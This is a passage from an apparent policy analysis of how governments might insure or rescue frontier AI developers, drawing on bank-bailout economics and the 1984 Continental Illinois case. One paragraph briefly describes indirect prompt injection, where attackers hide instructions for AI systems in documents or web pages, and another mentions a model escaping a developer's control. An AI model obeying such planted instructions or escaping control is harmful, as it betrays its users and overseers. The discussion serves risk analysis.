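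An uncovered developer therefore spends $6 billion on care and $3 billion on interest that its covered rival doesn't have to. The rival can use the $9 billion to cut prices or buy computers. Unless the government verifies that covered developers take care, a short list puts the developers that still take precautions at a disadvantage.

A short list of covered companies would hurt new companies most. Start-ups already often seek to join or sell themselves to larger companies because training a general-purpose model costs so much, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Start-ups left off the list would also pay more for capital, and a hospital would have good reason to choose a supplier that the government has promised to keep open.

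If the uncovered developers left the market, losing a covered one would do more damage. The failure of one developer costs the economy $10 billion in lost services when five are running, but $1 trillion when only two are left. A short list of covered developers could therefore create much of the dependence that the government meant it to guard against.

Private insurance could split the industry in a similar way. Trout considers a law that would require developers to carry insurance but let them buy it from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. The largest developers would insure themselves, and the others would have to look for cover that hardly anyone sells. He would therefore ban pure captives. He suggests that if the requirement extended to smaller developers, the amount of cover could grow with a developer's activity.

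Trout was less worried about barriers to entry in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout accepts there that liability would make it harder for new developers to enter, but cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. If they are right, a short list of covered developers would remove little competition that would otherwise have lasted. Three years of new entrants and open models might suggest the opposite, and a government drawing up a list would have to guess which view is correct.

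A short list could also start a race to get onto it. The developer ranked third would gain $27 billion a year by overtaking the second, and the quickest way might be to release models sooner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. If the government chose the largest developers, one that delayed could also lose its place on the list. Freezing the list would end the race, but it would also protect the current leaders long after better companies had appeared.

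### Choosing the criterion

Size is the simplest criterion, though governments would have to decide how to measure it. Many AI laws and proposals use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more companies as the frontier moves, including small ones that may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also miss important models, as earlier ones did when developers began adding large amounts of later-stage training to improve reasoning. Ball would regulate companies rather than models.

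Size, however it is measured, is only a rough guide to which developers are worth rescuing, because it does not show how easily their customers could switch. The government could instead cover developers that supply critical services. This fits the reason for having a backstop, but it rewards developers for making their customers dependent on them. A developer close to qualifying for coverage would gain by building its models so deeply into hospital systems that they are hard to replace. The government could weaken this incentive by guaranteeing the service, whoever provides it. It would promise hospitals a working model after an incident and choose which developer to rescue by how quickly each could deliver one.

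A third option is to cover every developer that passes a safety inspection. If all five passed, the government would pay $37.5 billion a year, compared with $22.5 billion for covering only two inspected developers. The extra $15 billion would avoid the race for size and the disadvantage to uncovered rivals. Covering everyone who passed would be better if covering only two cost the economy more than $15 billion a year in lost competition.

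Inspectors would make mistakes, but covering all five developers with inspection is still better than covering two without it, as long as inspection preserves at least 73 per cent of the value of care. That threshold is hard to meet when outsiders have to judge whether a developer's tests would catch a danger that nobody has seen before.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* presents a model in which audits and fines raise safety investment without public funds, but also reduce the profits from adopting AI, which may slow its spread. Subsidies in the model raise both safety investment and profits, but taxpayers pay for them. Cover that depends on inspection would combine the two approaches, because the promise of a rescue is itself a subsidy.

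### A fee for every large developer

The published proposals mostly concern a developer's liabilities rather than a promise to keep the developer in business. The difference may matter little to the owners, because either protection reduces their losses.

The indemnity programme that Trout proposed in 2024 comes closest to universal coverage. Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute (compute adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods) would have to join. The government would take on liabilities too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee for each training run. Trout chose direct indemnity over reinsurance, in which the state insures private insurers, because indemnity lets the government influence developers' incentives without going through another company.

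To set the fee, an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would then survey experts, perhaps once a year, on how likely a model of a given size is to cause each disaster within a given period. The experts would include the developers, since they know the most about their models. Developers could not train a new frontier model unless they had taken part in the latest survey.

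Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout proposes countering this with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answers and predict what others will answer, and the method pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Trout would therefore include far more independent experts than developers. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimates when setting that developer's fee. Developers could still collude to understate the risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout would also impose heavy fines for collusion and offer modest rewards to whistleblowers.

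In the five-developer example, the fee could restore care without being very accurate. Care costs $6 billion a year and is worth $3 billion to owners who are certain of a rescue, so they would pay for care if skipping it raised their fee by more than $3 billion. Skipping care adds $30 billion a year to society's expected losses, so the fee would have to reflect only a tenth of the extra risk.

But the fee does have to depend on how careful the developer is. Trout criticises the fees under the Price-Anderson Act, which depended on a nuclear plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to take other precautions. The fee he proposes would depend on effective compute and the experts' estimates of risk. If it depended mostly on compute, developers would have a reason to train smaller models but little reason to test them better. The experts would also need to know which developers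 were careful, and much of that information is private.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects of their choice, and the government would top up the ones with the broadest support, a method called quadratic financing. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get $12 million of public money, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get none.

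Trout acknowledges that the survey and funding methods both need more testing, and he recommends an expiry date for the programme. Under his design, developers pay before any disaster, so the fee can encourage them to guard even against disasters so large that no government would be left to compensate anyone.

### Private insurers first, the state last

Trout and colleagues sketch a different arrangement in a part of their 2026 report that they call preliminary. Private insurers would pay the first losses from a catastrophe, a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers would pay the next, and the state would pay the rest. They take the structure from American nuclear power, where insurers cover about $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government comes last.

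They expect private markets to manage catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. As a rule of thumb, they consider losses above $50 billion almost impossible to insure privately. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a disaster occurs, could add a little cover. These bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market, and somebody still has to assess the risk before investors will buy them.

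This scheme would cover every developer in the mutual, which could easily mean every frontier developer, since there are so few. The government would keep them careful by demanding security measures, transparency and premiums in return for promising in advance to cover the largest losses. A government that waits until after an incident gives up most of this bargaining power. The government could also help insurers set prices by sharing summary scores from classified tests of the models, such as tests of whether they help people build biological weapons.

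After a common incident, however, the layers below the state would pay very little. The mutual's members would all be bankrupt. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that ordinary businesses suffer because of a failure at an upstream model provider. A hospital's own policy might then pay nothing when its AI supplier went down, and the government would bear more of the loss.

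Trout makes a separate argument for a short list, which is that insurers would inspect the developers on it more closely. He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. In the first, many developers and their business customers must buy around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price, spread their attention over many clients and learn about the risk only as claims came in. In the second, only a few companies at the frontier must buy cover, with a limit of perhaps $2 billion or more, and only for catastrophes. An insurer with so much at stake on so few clients would have to study each one closely before anything went wrong.

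Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies offer cover through a joint pool if the developers did not form one. Even $2 billion is tiny next to a $1 trillion harm, so the main benefit would be a specialist institution that stood to lose its own money if developers were careless. That institution could verify that developers were careful, which a larger public backstop would depend on.

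Trout's earlier paper on the nuclear precedent proposes making developers strictly liable for catastrophes (liable without proof of fault), up to a cap. He argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care. The care in the example happens to break even at exactly $200 billion, since 3 per cent of that is $6 billion. A measure that reduced risk by the same amount for $12 billion a year would break even only if owners had $400 billion at stake. So the right cap depends on what the best available precautions cost, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

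### Protection in exchange for certification

Ball would let developers choose whether to be covered. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards, and developers could apply to one of these bodies for certification and be audited by it once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. The idea resembles the SAFETY Act, an American law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology.

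Ball's main argument is that frontier AI is becoming a basic technology on which everything else depends. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company for a criminal's use of its lines, and he thinks it equally unworkable to hold a developer responsible for everything people do with general intelligence. He also objects to lawsuits because lawyers tend to pursue the richest company rather than the guiltiest, and because roughly half of the money awarded goes to legal and administrative costs. Under the federal programme for vaccine injuries, an estimated 85 per cent of the money reaches victims.

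The protection would not apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not apply if a model escaped while the developer itself was using it, so the developer in the $1 trillion case would still owe the full amount. But if an attacker caused the same damage with a certified model, the victims would have no claim against a developer that had followed the rules. Ball mentions that weakening or removing the protection above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, could narrow this gap.

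A certified developer's care would depend mostly on its certifier. Developers choose and pay their certifiers, so they might pick the most lenient. To guard against this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses protection. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for approving careless ones.

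Ball's proposal would do little about the lost services in the five-developer example, because it offers no public money and no promise to keep developers in business. A certified developer whose systems were down for weeks might owe victims nothing and still run out of cash. The hospitals would still lose its models, and many victims would go unpaid unless the state compensated them separately.

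### Covering no one

Others would rather make developers pay for everything. The model law in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would hold frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. It would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and capable of causing such harm. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to smaller companies. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. The institute's summary of the model law includes neither a cap on damages nor any public money.

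Strict liability can make developers more careful even when they could never pay the full damages. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the company holds the evidence. Suppose victims would succeed only one time in three, and that owners take care only to avoid losing in court. Care would then be worth $5 billion a year to owners with $500 billion at stake, less than the $6 billion it costs. If victims did not have to prove fault, it would be worth $15 billion.

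However, liability cannot keep hospitals running after a common incident, and in the table, covering nobody costs $132.5 billion a year. That cost would be far lower if customers could manage without the developers. If backup systems cut the damage from losing all five developers to $400 billion, covering nobody would cost $20 billion a year plus the price of the backups. This would be slightly cheaper than covering two inspected developers in the original example if the backups cost less than $2.5 billion a year.

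Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that the public should pay. Tran notes that many scholars support compensating victims of AI without proof of fault, but far fewer want the state to fund all of it. Private companies develop most AI for profit, and their products are not clearly a public good as vaccines are. State funding could leave taxpayers with the losses while owners kept the profits, make companies less careful, and encourage countries to compete by loosening their rules. Tran makes an exception where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, and suggests considering layers of compensation like those used for nuclear power.

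Tran also argues that a slow government response to an AI incident might do less damage than a slow response to a pandemic or a financial crash. The example depends most on this claim. If hospitals and payment firms could wait a few months for a replacement, keeping the first developer open would be worth much less than $1.5 trillion. If that value fell below $630 billion, the government would do best to cover nobody, unless it could verify care. With verified care, covering nobody would be best only if the value fell below the $150 billion cost of the rescue.

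## Whom the government will cover when it cannot bind itself

Suppose nothing holds the government to the list it announced in 2027. After an incident, officials rescue a developer whenever keeping it running looks worth more than the $150 billion a rescue costs. If one incident disables all five developers in the example, officials rescue only two, because keeping a third running is worth only $100 billion.

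They also refuse to rescue a developer that fails alone, and owners who foresee this keep paying for precautions. A government that could bind itself perfectly would make the same choices, and the yearly cost would be the same, about $22.5 billion. So in this example the government makes the right number of rescues without any commitment. That stops being true if developers can influence whether they fail alone or together, or if officials value a rescue at more than it is worth to the economy.

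### Why the names are harder to keep

Suppose the list names developers A and B, but by 2029 the hospitals have moved to developer C. After an incident that hits all three, restoring C and one other developer would be worth $2.7 trillion, while restoring A and B would be worth $2.5 trillion. Keeping to the list would cost the economy $200 billion, so officials rescue C and drop either A or B. If C's owners expected this, they had cover all along without paying a fee or accepting inspections.

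The government can also break its promise by refusing to rescue a company on the list. Suppose A fails while the other four keep running. Some hospitals chose A because it was on the list, but a rescue would cost $150 billion and save $10 billion, so officials refuse. Lenders who foresee this will charge A more from the start, which makes being on the list worth much less.

A government can more easily commit to a payment than rule one out. Congress could prevent the refusal by giving A a contract that courts would enforce, though this would waste $140 billion whenever A failed alone. It could not prevent the rescue of C in the same way, because nobody may have grounds to challenge the rescue in court.

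Listing A and B can partly make them the companies officials would cover anyway, though, because cheaper loans and the appeal of a guaranteed supplier may bring them the most critical customers within a few years. If a better company comes along, the list may no longer match the officials' choice.

### When officials gain from a rescue

Officials may also gain politically from saving a company. Suppose they value this gain at the same dollar amount whether the developer failed alone or with the others. They rescue a developer if its economic value plus this political gain exceeds $150 billion.

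| Political gain per rescue | Developers saved after a common incident | Saved after failing alone? | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $50bn | Two | No | $22.5bn |
| $50bn to $110bn | Three | No | $25bn |
| $110bn to $140bn | Four | No | $30.5bn |
| Above $140bn | Five | Yes | $187.5bn |

A moderate political gain from rescues does little harm. It leads officials to waste some money on a third or fourth developer, but owners still take care because they lose everything if their company fails alone. If the gain exceeds $140 billion, officials rescue even a developer that fails alone. All five developers then stop taking care, which costs $120 billion a year, and the extra rescues cost another $30 billion. A limited promise could therefore seem reliable for years and then fail after a small political change.

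### Why firms may gain from failing together

The calculations so far treat the 5 per cent chance of a common incident as fixed. But if officials rescue developers only when they fail together, each developer has a reason to take the same risks as the others. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) derived this result for banks in *Too many to fail*.

In their model, two banks borrow from insured depositors and lend to companies in one of two industries. The banks succeed or fail together if they choose the same industry, and independently if they choose different ones. A surviving bank can buy a failed one. Outside investors can too, but they run it less well. A regulator decides what to do with failed banks, aiming to maximize banking output minus the harm done by raising public money in a hurry.

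In an invented example, each bank has $100 billion of deposits. A bank that continues after the first period is expected to make $60 billion if a banker runs it and $40 billion if an outsider does. When one bank fails, the survivor buys it for the $40 billion an outsider would have offered, gaining $20 billion. The regulator is content with the sale because the bank stays with people who know how to run it.

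When both banks fail, no banker is left to buy them. Selling to outsiders wastes $20 billion per bank. A bailout avoids this waste, but the regulator gives up $40 billion per bank in sale proceeds and must raise that money from taxpayers. If raising each dollar in an emergency costs society 30 cents, replacing the lost proceeds costs $12 billion per bank. That is less than $20 billion, so the regulator bails out both banks.

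The banks foresee this when they choose an industry. They compare what owners keep in a bailout with what they would gain by surviving alone and buying their rival. They choose the same industry if

(1 − s) × π > g

where s is the share of the bank that the regulator takes in a bailout, π is the bank's later profit and g is the gain from buying a failed rival. Here π is $60 billion and g is $20 billion, so the regulator could keep the banks apart by taking more than two thirds of each bailed-out bank. However, owners left with too small a share prefer bad projects that benefit them personally. If they need at least 70 per cent to run the bank properly, the regulator can take only 30 per cent. Owners then keep $42 billion, and both banks choose the same industry.

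If each bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, both fail 10 per cent of the time when they choose the same industry and 1 per cent of the time when they choose different ones. When the banks herd and the regulator bails them out, the expected cost to society is $6 billion. If the regulator could bind itself to sell both banks to outsiders, they would choose different industries and the expected cost would fall to $4 billion. But once both have failed, bailing them out saves $16 billion, so the threat to sell is not credible.

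With these numbers the regulator saves both banks or neither. Acharya and Yorulmazer note that if the cost of public money rises with the amount spent, the regulator may save one bank and sell the other. In the five-developer example, officials also stop partway, after two rescues, but they do so because each further rescue brings less benefit at the same cost.

Small banks have the strongest incentive to herd. A small bank tries to copy a large one because it may get a bailout if both fail, and it gains nothing by surviving alone, since it cannot afford to buy the large bank. Where a bailout is better than liquidation, the large bank gets one whether or not the small bank fails. It therefore tries to be different from the small bank, hoping to survive and buy it.

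The evidence fits this account but does not prove it. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a 1987 study by Jain and Gupta, who found that American regional banks followed the lending decisions of 24 large banks before the developing-country debt crisis of 1982–84. But bankers may also copy each other to protect their reputations, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else looks less foolish. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that no direct evidence links herding to regulators' habit of rescuing banks that fail together.

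### Would AI developers do the same?

Suppose one of the five developers considers replacing the software they all share with its own system, which has the same 5 per cent yearly chance of failing. If it stays and the shared software fails, officials pick two of the five developers to rescue. A rescue is worth $400 billion to a developer's owners, so a two in five chance of one is worth $160 billion. If the developer leaves and its own system fails, it fails alone and is not rescued. But if the shared software fails, the developer is still running and can take its rivals' customers. Leaving pays only if taking those customers is worth more than $160 billion.

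Surviving alone might well be worthwhile for a leading developer, since every hospital and payment firm in the country would want to buy from it for a while. But it would not have enough computers to serve them all, and officials would soon bring back a competitor. The public might also turn against the only AI company still running. A small developer could take on few new customers and has more to gain from failing alongside others, as in the banking model. If officials saved four of the five developers, a developer would need to gain more than $320 billion from surviving alone to make leaving the group worthwhile. If they saved every developer in every case, developers would have no reason to fail together or to be careful.

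Developers also share suppliers and methods for ordinary reasons. The best chips may come from one company, and researchers copy techniques that work. The prospect of a rescue adds about $8 billion a year (5 per cent of $160 billion) to the value of sharing, but that may matter little if switching to a rival supplier's chips would set a developer back by a year. Incidents that hit several developers at once could therefore be likely even if no developer thinks about bailouts.

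Nobody knows how likely a single attack is to bankrupt several AI developers. Leung and colleagues identify indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI system in a document or web page, as a main way to attack AI-based work tools. They cite a reported vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's efforts to harden its Atlas browser. Products from different companies can therefore share a weakness, but that falls far short of showing that one attack could cause losses on that scale.

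Acharya and Yorulmazer's regulator counts only lost banking output and the cost of public money. An AI incident that strikes many developers at once would also hurt patients and other third parties, and rescuing the developers afterwards would not undo that harm. The government therefore has more reason to stop developers from sharing a fatal weakness than the banking model implies.

### Naming groups by supplier

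*Too-Many-To-Fail and the Design of Bailout Regimes* (Wagner and Zeng, 2024) comes closest to studying a list, announced in advance, of whom the government will cover. It shows that a government can sometimes keep to such a list even when it cannot bind itself.

Their model has many banks and two projects, one with a higher return than the other. The projects never fail at the same time. Surviving banks can take over projects from failed ones, but each extra project a bank takes on is worth less. Some clustering in the higher-return project is useful, but if every bank chose it, no bank would survive its failure to take over projects. When enough banks fail, the regulator rescues some of them, and stops when another rescue would cost as much as it saves. If the regulator picks them at random, too many banks choose the higher-return project in the hope of a bailout.

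Wagner and Zeng would instead assign each bank to a project group beforehand. When a project fails, the regulator rescues only the banks in that project's group. A bank that switches to the popular project is not rescued if that project fails, so it has no reason to switch. The regulator has no reason to break the rule either, because it makes the same number of rescues as before and does not care which of several identical banks it saves.

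In the five-developer example, the government could assign three developers to chip supplier X and two to supplier Y. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that disables its customers, and the two never fail together. If X fails, two developers keep running and the economy loses $150 billion of services. If Y fails, three keep running and it loses $50 billion. Neither failure justifies a rescue. The expected cost is $10 billion a year, less than half the expected cost when all five share a supplier.

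Now suppose a developer in the Y group switches to X. If X then fails, only one developer is left, and officials want to rescue one of the other four. A one in four chance of a rescue is worth $100 billion to the owners of the developer that switched. Under Wagner and Zeng's rule, officials would pick one of the three developers that belong with X, so the developer that switched would have no chance of a rescue.

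The rule fails if the developer that switched is the one the hospitals need. Officials then care which developer they cover, and they will be tempted to break the rule whenever the difference in value outweighs the embarrassment of breaking it. Banks with the same kind of loans may be close substitutes, but five developers with different products and customers probably aren't.

If the regulator cannot assign banks to groups, it can tax those that join the popular group an amount equal to the expected value of the bailout. Banks can also be divided between two regulators, each concerned only with the banks it oversees. A bank that departs from the others under its regulator tends to fail when they are healthy, so that regulator sees no need to save it. But each regulator ignores the profits that the other's banks make by taking over failed projects, so it rescues too many banks. For AI, separate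 American and European authorities might have a similar effect if each cared only about developers at home, but they may also care about foreign developers because a hospital in one place may depend on a model from the other.

### Why a careful developer may give up

Some forms of government help reach a whole industry at once. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models this kind of help for banks that choose how much short-term debt to take on. More debt lets them invest more, but they need new loans if a shock hits. The central bank can help by lowering interest rates, but this makes borrowing cheaper for everyone, including companies with poor projects, and leads people to expect the same help next time. These drawbacks are roughly the same whether few or many banks are in trouble, so the central bank acts only if many are.

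The government therefore helps a troubled bank only when most of the industry is in trouble too. Farhi and Tirole conclude that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". If banks can choose how closely their risks match those of other banks, they make them as similar as possible. An investor would normally prefer risks that differ from other people's, since money is worth most when others have lost theirs.

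After an AI incident, Congress might pass a law that limits damages for every developer. Suppose the law would cost society $300 billion regardless of how many developers it saved. If two developers were still operating, saving the other three would be worth $150 billion, so Congress would not pass the law. If only one were still operating, saving the other four would be worth $1.15 trillion, so Congress would pass it.

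Suppose a security programme costs each developer $6 billion a year and prevents a flaw that, in 3 per cent of years, would bankrupt every developer without it. If a developer's rivals all run the programme, skipping it would cost the developer's owners an expected $15 billion a year, which is 3 per cent of their $500 billion stake, so the developer runs it too. But if at least three rivals skip the programme, the developer's failure alongside theirs would trigger a rescue under the law. The rescue would save 80 per cent of the owners' stake, reducing their expected loss to $3 billion a year. That is less than the $6 billion they save by skipping the programme, so the developer skips it too. The industry could therefore settle into either running the programme or skipping it, depending on what each developer expects the others to do.

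With only five developers, one company's choice can decide whether Congress acts. This makes it easier for developers to coordinate on being careless, but they could also check that their rivals are running the programme. Farhi and Tirole find that their main results hold even when the government can pay banks directly, because it cannot tell which ones are really in distress. With five AI developers, officials could more easily see which were in distress and lend only to those, though a developer might exaggerate how much money it needed. The argument therefore applies mostly to industry-wide measures such as liability limits.

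Farhi and Tirole would limit the risk that banks take beforehand. If regulation is expensive, they would apply it only to the institutions that the government would be most tempted to save. Breaking large banks into smaller ones would not help in their model, since the small banks could still all take the same risk together. For AI, this suggests that a government unable to control whom it rescues should at least inspect the companies it is most likely to rescue, whether or not they are on its list.

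Zaretski (2025), in *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts*, is more favourable to industry-wide support. In Zaretski's model, banks that stay in business can expect future transfers, partly at the expense of new entrants. This makes a bank worth more to its managers, so they are less tempted to run off with its assets. Zaretski finds no collective moral hazard, but considers only outcomes in which banks behave alike, which largely excludes the possibility that one bank gambles because others do. The AI equivalent would reward developers for surviving, partly at the expense of new companies.

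### Saving the safest developers

Philippon and Wang (2021), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that a government cannot refuse to support its banks in a crisis. The total it pays depends on the banks' combined capital shortfall, and the government cannot credibly promise a different total. But it can choose how to divide the money, and can give more to the banks that came through the crisis best.

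Each bank in the model decides how much profit to give up in normal times to lose less in a crisis. The government cannot observe this choice directly, but it sees the results and ranks the banks. Everyone knows the typical bank will receive help, yet no bank wants to finish in the bottom half. In the simplest version of the model, this competition makes banks as careful as they would be if the government could fully commit.

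In the five-developer example, officials could rescue the two developers with the best safety records after an incident that hit all five. Such an incident has a 5 per cent chance each year and a rescue is worth $400 billion to a developer's owners, so a guaranteed place in the top two would be worth $20 billion a year. If all five take equal care, each has a 40 per cent chance of a place, worth $8 billion a year. A developer that dropped its safety programme to save $6 billion, and was then sure to rank last, would lose that $8 billion, so the prospect of rescue would encourage care in this case.

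This depends on an accurate ranking. The ranking gives the developer enough reason to keep its $6 billion programme only if dropping the programme would cut the developer's chance of rescue by at least 30 percentage points. If inspectors could barely tell careful developers from careless ones, dropping it might cut that chance by only 5 points, a loss worth $1 billion a year.

Companies are much harder to rank by safety than banks are by losses. A bank's bad risks eventually show up in its accounts. An AI developer's accounts mostly leave out harm to strangers, so a ranking by financial results could favour the company that spent the least on protecting them. Officials may also learn little about which company had been more careful from an incident that brings down all five for the same reason. They could use earlier audits, or look at who reported the flaw and who contained the damage fastest,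 though the fastest company might simply have had the most engineers.

Even a perfect ranking would not always bind officials. If the third-safest developer supplies the hospitals and restoring it would be worth $200 billion more than restoring the second-safest, officials will be tempted to ignore the order. Philippon and Wang find the same problem when banks are poor substitutes for each other, because each bank then knows the government will partly insure it. They propose giving the best performers a right to the support they were promised. The government may still help the weak banks, but it has to pay the strong ones more, which makes the whole rescue more expensive. This solution relies on a promise to pay, which is the kind of promise governments find easiest to keep.

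Owners also cannot lose more than they have invested, so the government may need to offer a large prize to influence them. Philippon and Wang therefore find that, contrary to the usual view, a government with more money to spend can make banks more careful. The scheme fails if helping one bank also helps others. The government then always saves the most connected bank first, and that bank takes as much risk as it can. A developer that rented computers to its rivals might be in the same position, since restoring its service would also restore part of theirs.

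In *Let the Worst One Fail*, a discussion of the paper at a European Central Bank conference, Pagel (2022) asks whether a government could persuade the public to accept such a scheme. That would be harder for AI, since officials would be paying companies whose models had just hurt people, and paying the best of them the most. Pagel also points out that individuals inside a bank make its investment decisions. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who expects to change jobs in two years may not worry much about where the company will rank after an incident that might never happen.

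### Keeping developers guessing

A government could also refuse to say whom it would save. In the earlier single-developer calculation, owners paid for care unless they thought a rescue was more than 75 per cent likely, so officials would only need to keep owners' estimate at or below that level.

Silence alone may not create enough doubt, because owners can make the same calculations as officials. If restoring two developers after a common incident is worth $2.5 trillion and costs $300 billion, nobody will believe that the government might restore none. A promise to decide by coin toss would not help, since officials could ignore the result. They could credibly draw lots to choose which two of the five developers to save, as long as all five were equally useful. Each developer would then have a 40 per cent chance of rescue, low enough to keep it careful. Developers on a public list, however,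 would feel sure of rescue after a common incident.

The government may also be uncertain itself, because officials often cannot tell whether a failing bank's trouble will spread to other banks. Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, argue that this uncertainty can restrain bailouts as a binding promise would. If the trouble is confined to one bank, healthy banks can take it over and a bailout would waste public money. Officials who think this is likely will let the first bank fail while they wait to learn more. No bank wants to be first, so each tries to be a little safer than its rivals. In the simplest version of the model, this competition removes all excessive borrowing, but it removes only some when luck also affects which bank fails first.

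The effect weakens when there are few banks. A healthy bank is then less likely to be able to take over the failed one, and officials learn less by waiting because they have fewer later decisions to get right. The effect also weakens if one bank is so large that no other could take it over. The government rescues that bank even if it fails first, so it borrows too much. Smaller banks can then borrow almost as much without becoming the first to fail. Frontier AI has both problems because it has only a few developers and some are much larger than others.

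Shared software gives officials another reason to rescue a failed developer, because a common incident could bring down all five. Suppose that in a common incident the developers fail one after another over two weeks, and that waiting for a second failure would cost the economy $500 billion. If the first developer failed alone, rescuing it at once wastes $140 billion. After the first failure, officials therefore do best to wait only if they put the chance that it is part of a common incident below about 22 per cent. When all five developers take care, the combined chance of their separate incidents is 5 per cent a year, the same as the chance of a common incident. The first failure therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being part of a common incident, so officials rescue the developer immediately.

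But owners who expect an immediate rescue stop taking care. Separate incidents then become four times as frequent, and only one first failure in five is part of a common incident. Officials go back to waiting, which makes care worthwhile again, so neither side can keep to one course. If both sides understand the situation, then in equilibrium officials rescue the first developer to fail three times out of four, and a developer skips care six times out of seven. If the developers shared less software, so that the chance of a common incident were 1 per cent a year, officials would wait even when all five were careful, and the developers would stay careful.

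## Bank rescues: what happened when only some firms were covered

In September 1984, Congress held hearings on the rescue that May of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Todd Conover, who supervised the country's national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, gave testimony that investors took as a list of banks the government would not let fail.

Continental had bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. It also relied on large deposits that could be withdrawn overnight. *Too Big to Fail* (Hetzel 1991) puts the insured share of its deposits at only 10 per cent. When foreign depositors began to withdraw, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although the legal limit on coverage was $100,000. The FDIC's own history, *Continental Illinois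 and "Too Big to Fail"*, reports that almost 2,300 other banks had money in Continental, and 66 of them had more than their entire equity capital there. Staff of the House banking committee thought these figures overstated the danger, because they ignored deposit insurance and whatever Continental's assets would have fetched. The FDIC's chairman replied that small banks would still have lost over $1 billion and that some would have failed.

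The rescue ended an experiment in making large depositors bear losses. In 13 bank failures in 1983 and 1984, most of them in March and April 1984, the FDIC had paid uninsured depositors only the share of their money that it expected to recover from the bank's assets. It hoped to do the same for banks of every size, but the policy collapsed in May 1984 when a very large bank got into trouble.

The FDIC saved Continental under a 1950 law that let it keep a bank open if the bank was "essential" to its community. Hetzel thinks Congress probably had in mind rural areas with a single bank. The FDIC first used the power in 1971 for Unity Bank in Boston, because officials feared that the failure of what people saw as a Black institution would set off riots. Irvine Sprague, a director who voted for that rescue, believed it was one of a kind, but the agency soon saved a large Detroit bank for the same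 reason. By 1984 it was using a clause about local service to prevent a national banking crisis. Officials could similarly stretch a law that covered AI developers providing "critical" services.

Conover's statement was more an admission than a promise. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* quotes him as saying of failures among the largest banks that "we don't have a way right now" to manage them. According to R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government would not at the time let any of the 11 largest banks fail. Those banks had paid no fee for this protection and accepted no extra inspections in return.

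### What the 1984 list was worth

O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used an event study to measure how the news affected bank share prices. This method estimates how a share normally moves with the market and attributes any unusual movement around the announcement to the news. O'Hara and Shaw compared the banks that the Journal's story suggested were covered with other banks.

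*Estimating the extent of the 'too big to fail' problem* (Siegert and Willison, 2015), a review for the Bank of England, reports that the covered banks' shares rose by 1.3 per cent. Shares of the banks left off the list fell. Both effects varied with a bank's size and solvency. O'Hara and Shaw dated the news to the Journal's story, the day after the hearing, because the Dow Jones news wire had left Conover's remark out of its report. Investors also followed the newspaper's list for banks that Conover's office did not regulate.

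The 1.3 per cent probably understates the value of protection. Investors had known about Continental's rescue since May, so they may already have expected the government to save other large banks, and an event study measures only the reaction to unexpected news. But big banks' shares tend to move together, and other news about them could explain part of a gain over so short a period. The fall in the other banks' shares is harder to explain that way, but it makes sense if investors had thought that many banks might be saved and then learned which ones were covered.

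Cheaper borrowing benefits a bank's owners every year that it survives, which is why shareholders gained even though Continental's own shareholders lost almost everything. A government that promised to protect only an AI developer's lenders would therefore still make the developer's owners richer.

Borrowing costs show this more directly. Siegert and Willison describe a 2005 study by Morgan and Stiroh of how bond rates responded when a rating agency downgraded a bank by one notch. Before Conover's testimony, the interest rate on the bank's bonds rose by about 0.145 percentage points relative to safe debt, whether or not the bank was later listed. After the testimony, it rose by 0.40 points for banks off the list and 0.15 points for those on it. For a bank refinancing $10 billion of such bonds, a one-notch downgrade would add $40 million a year in interest if the bank was off the list and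 $15 million if it was on it.

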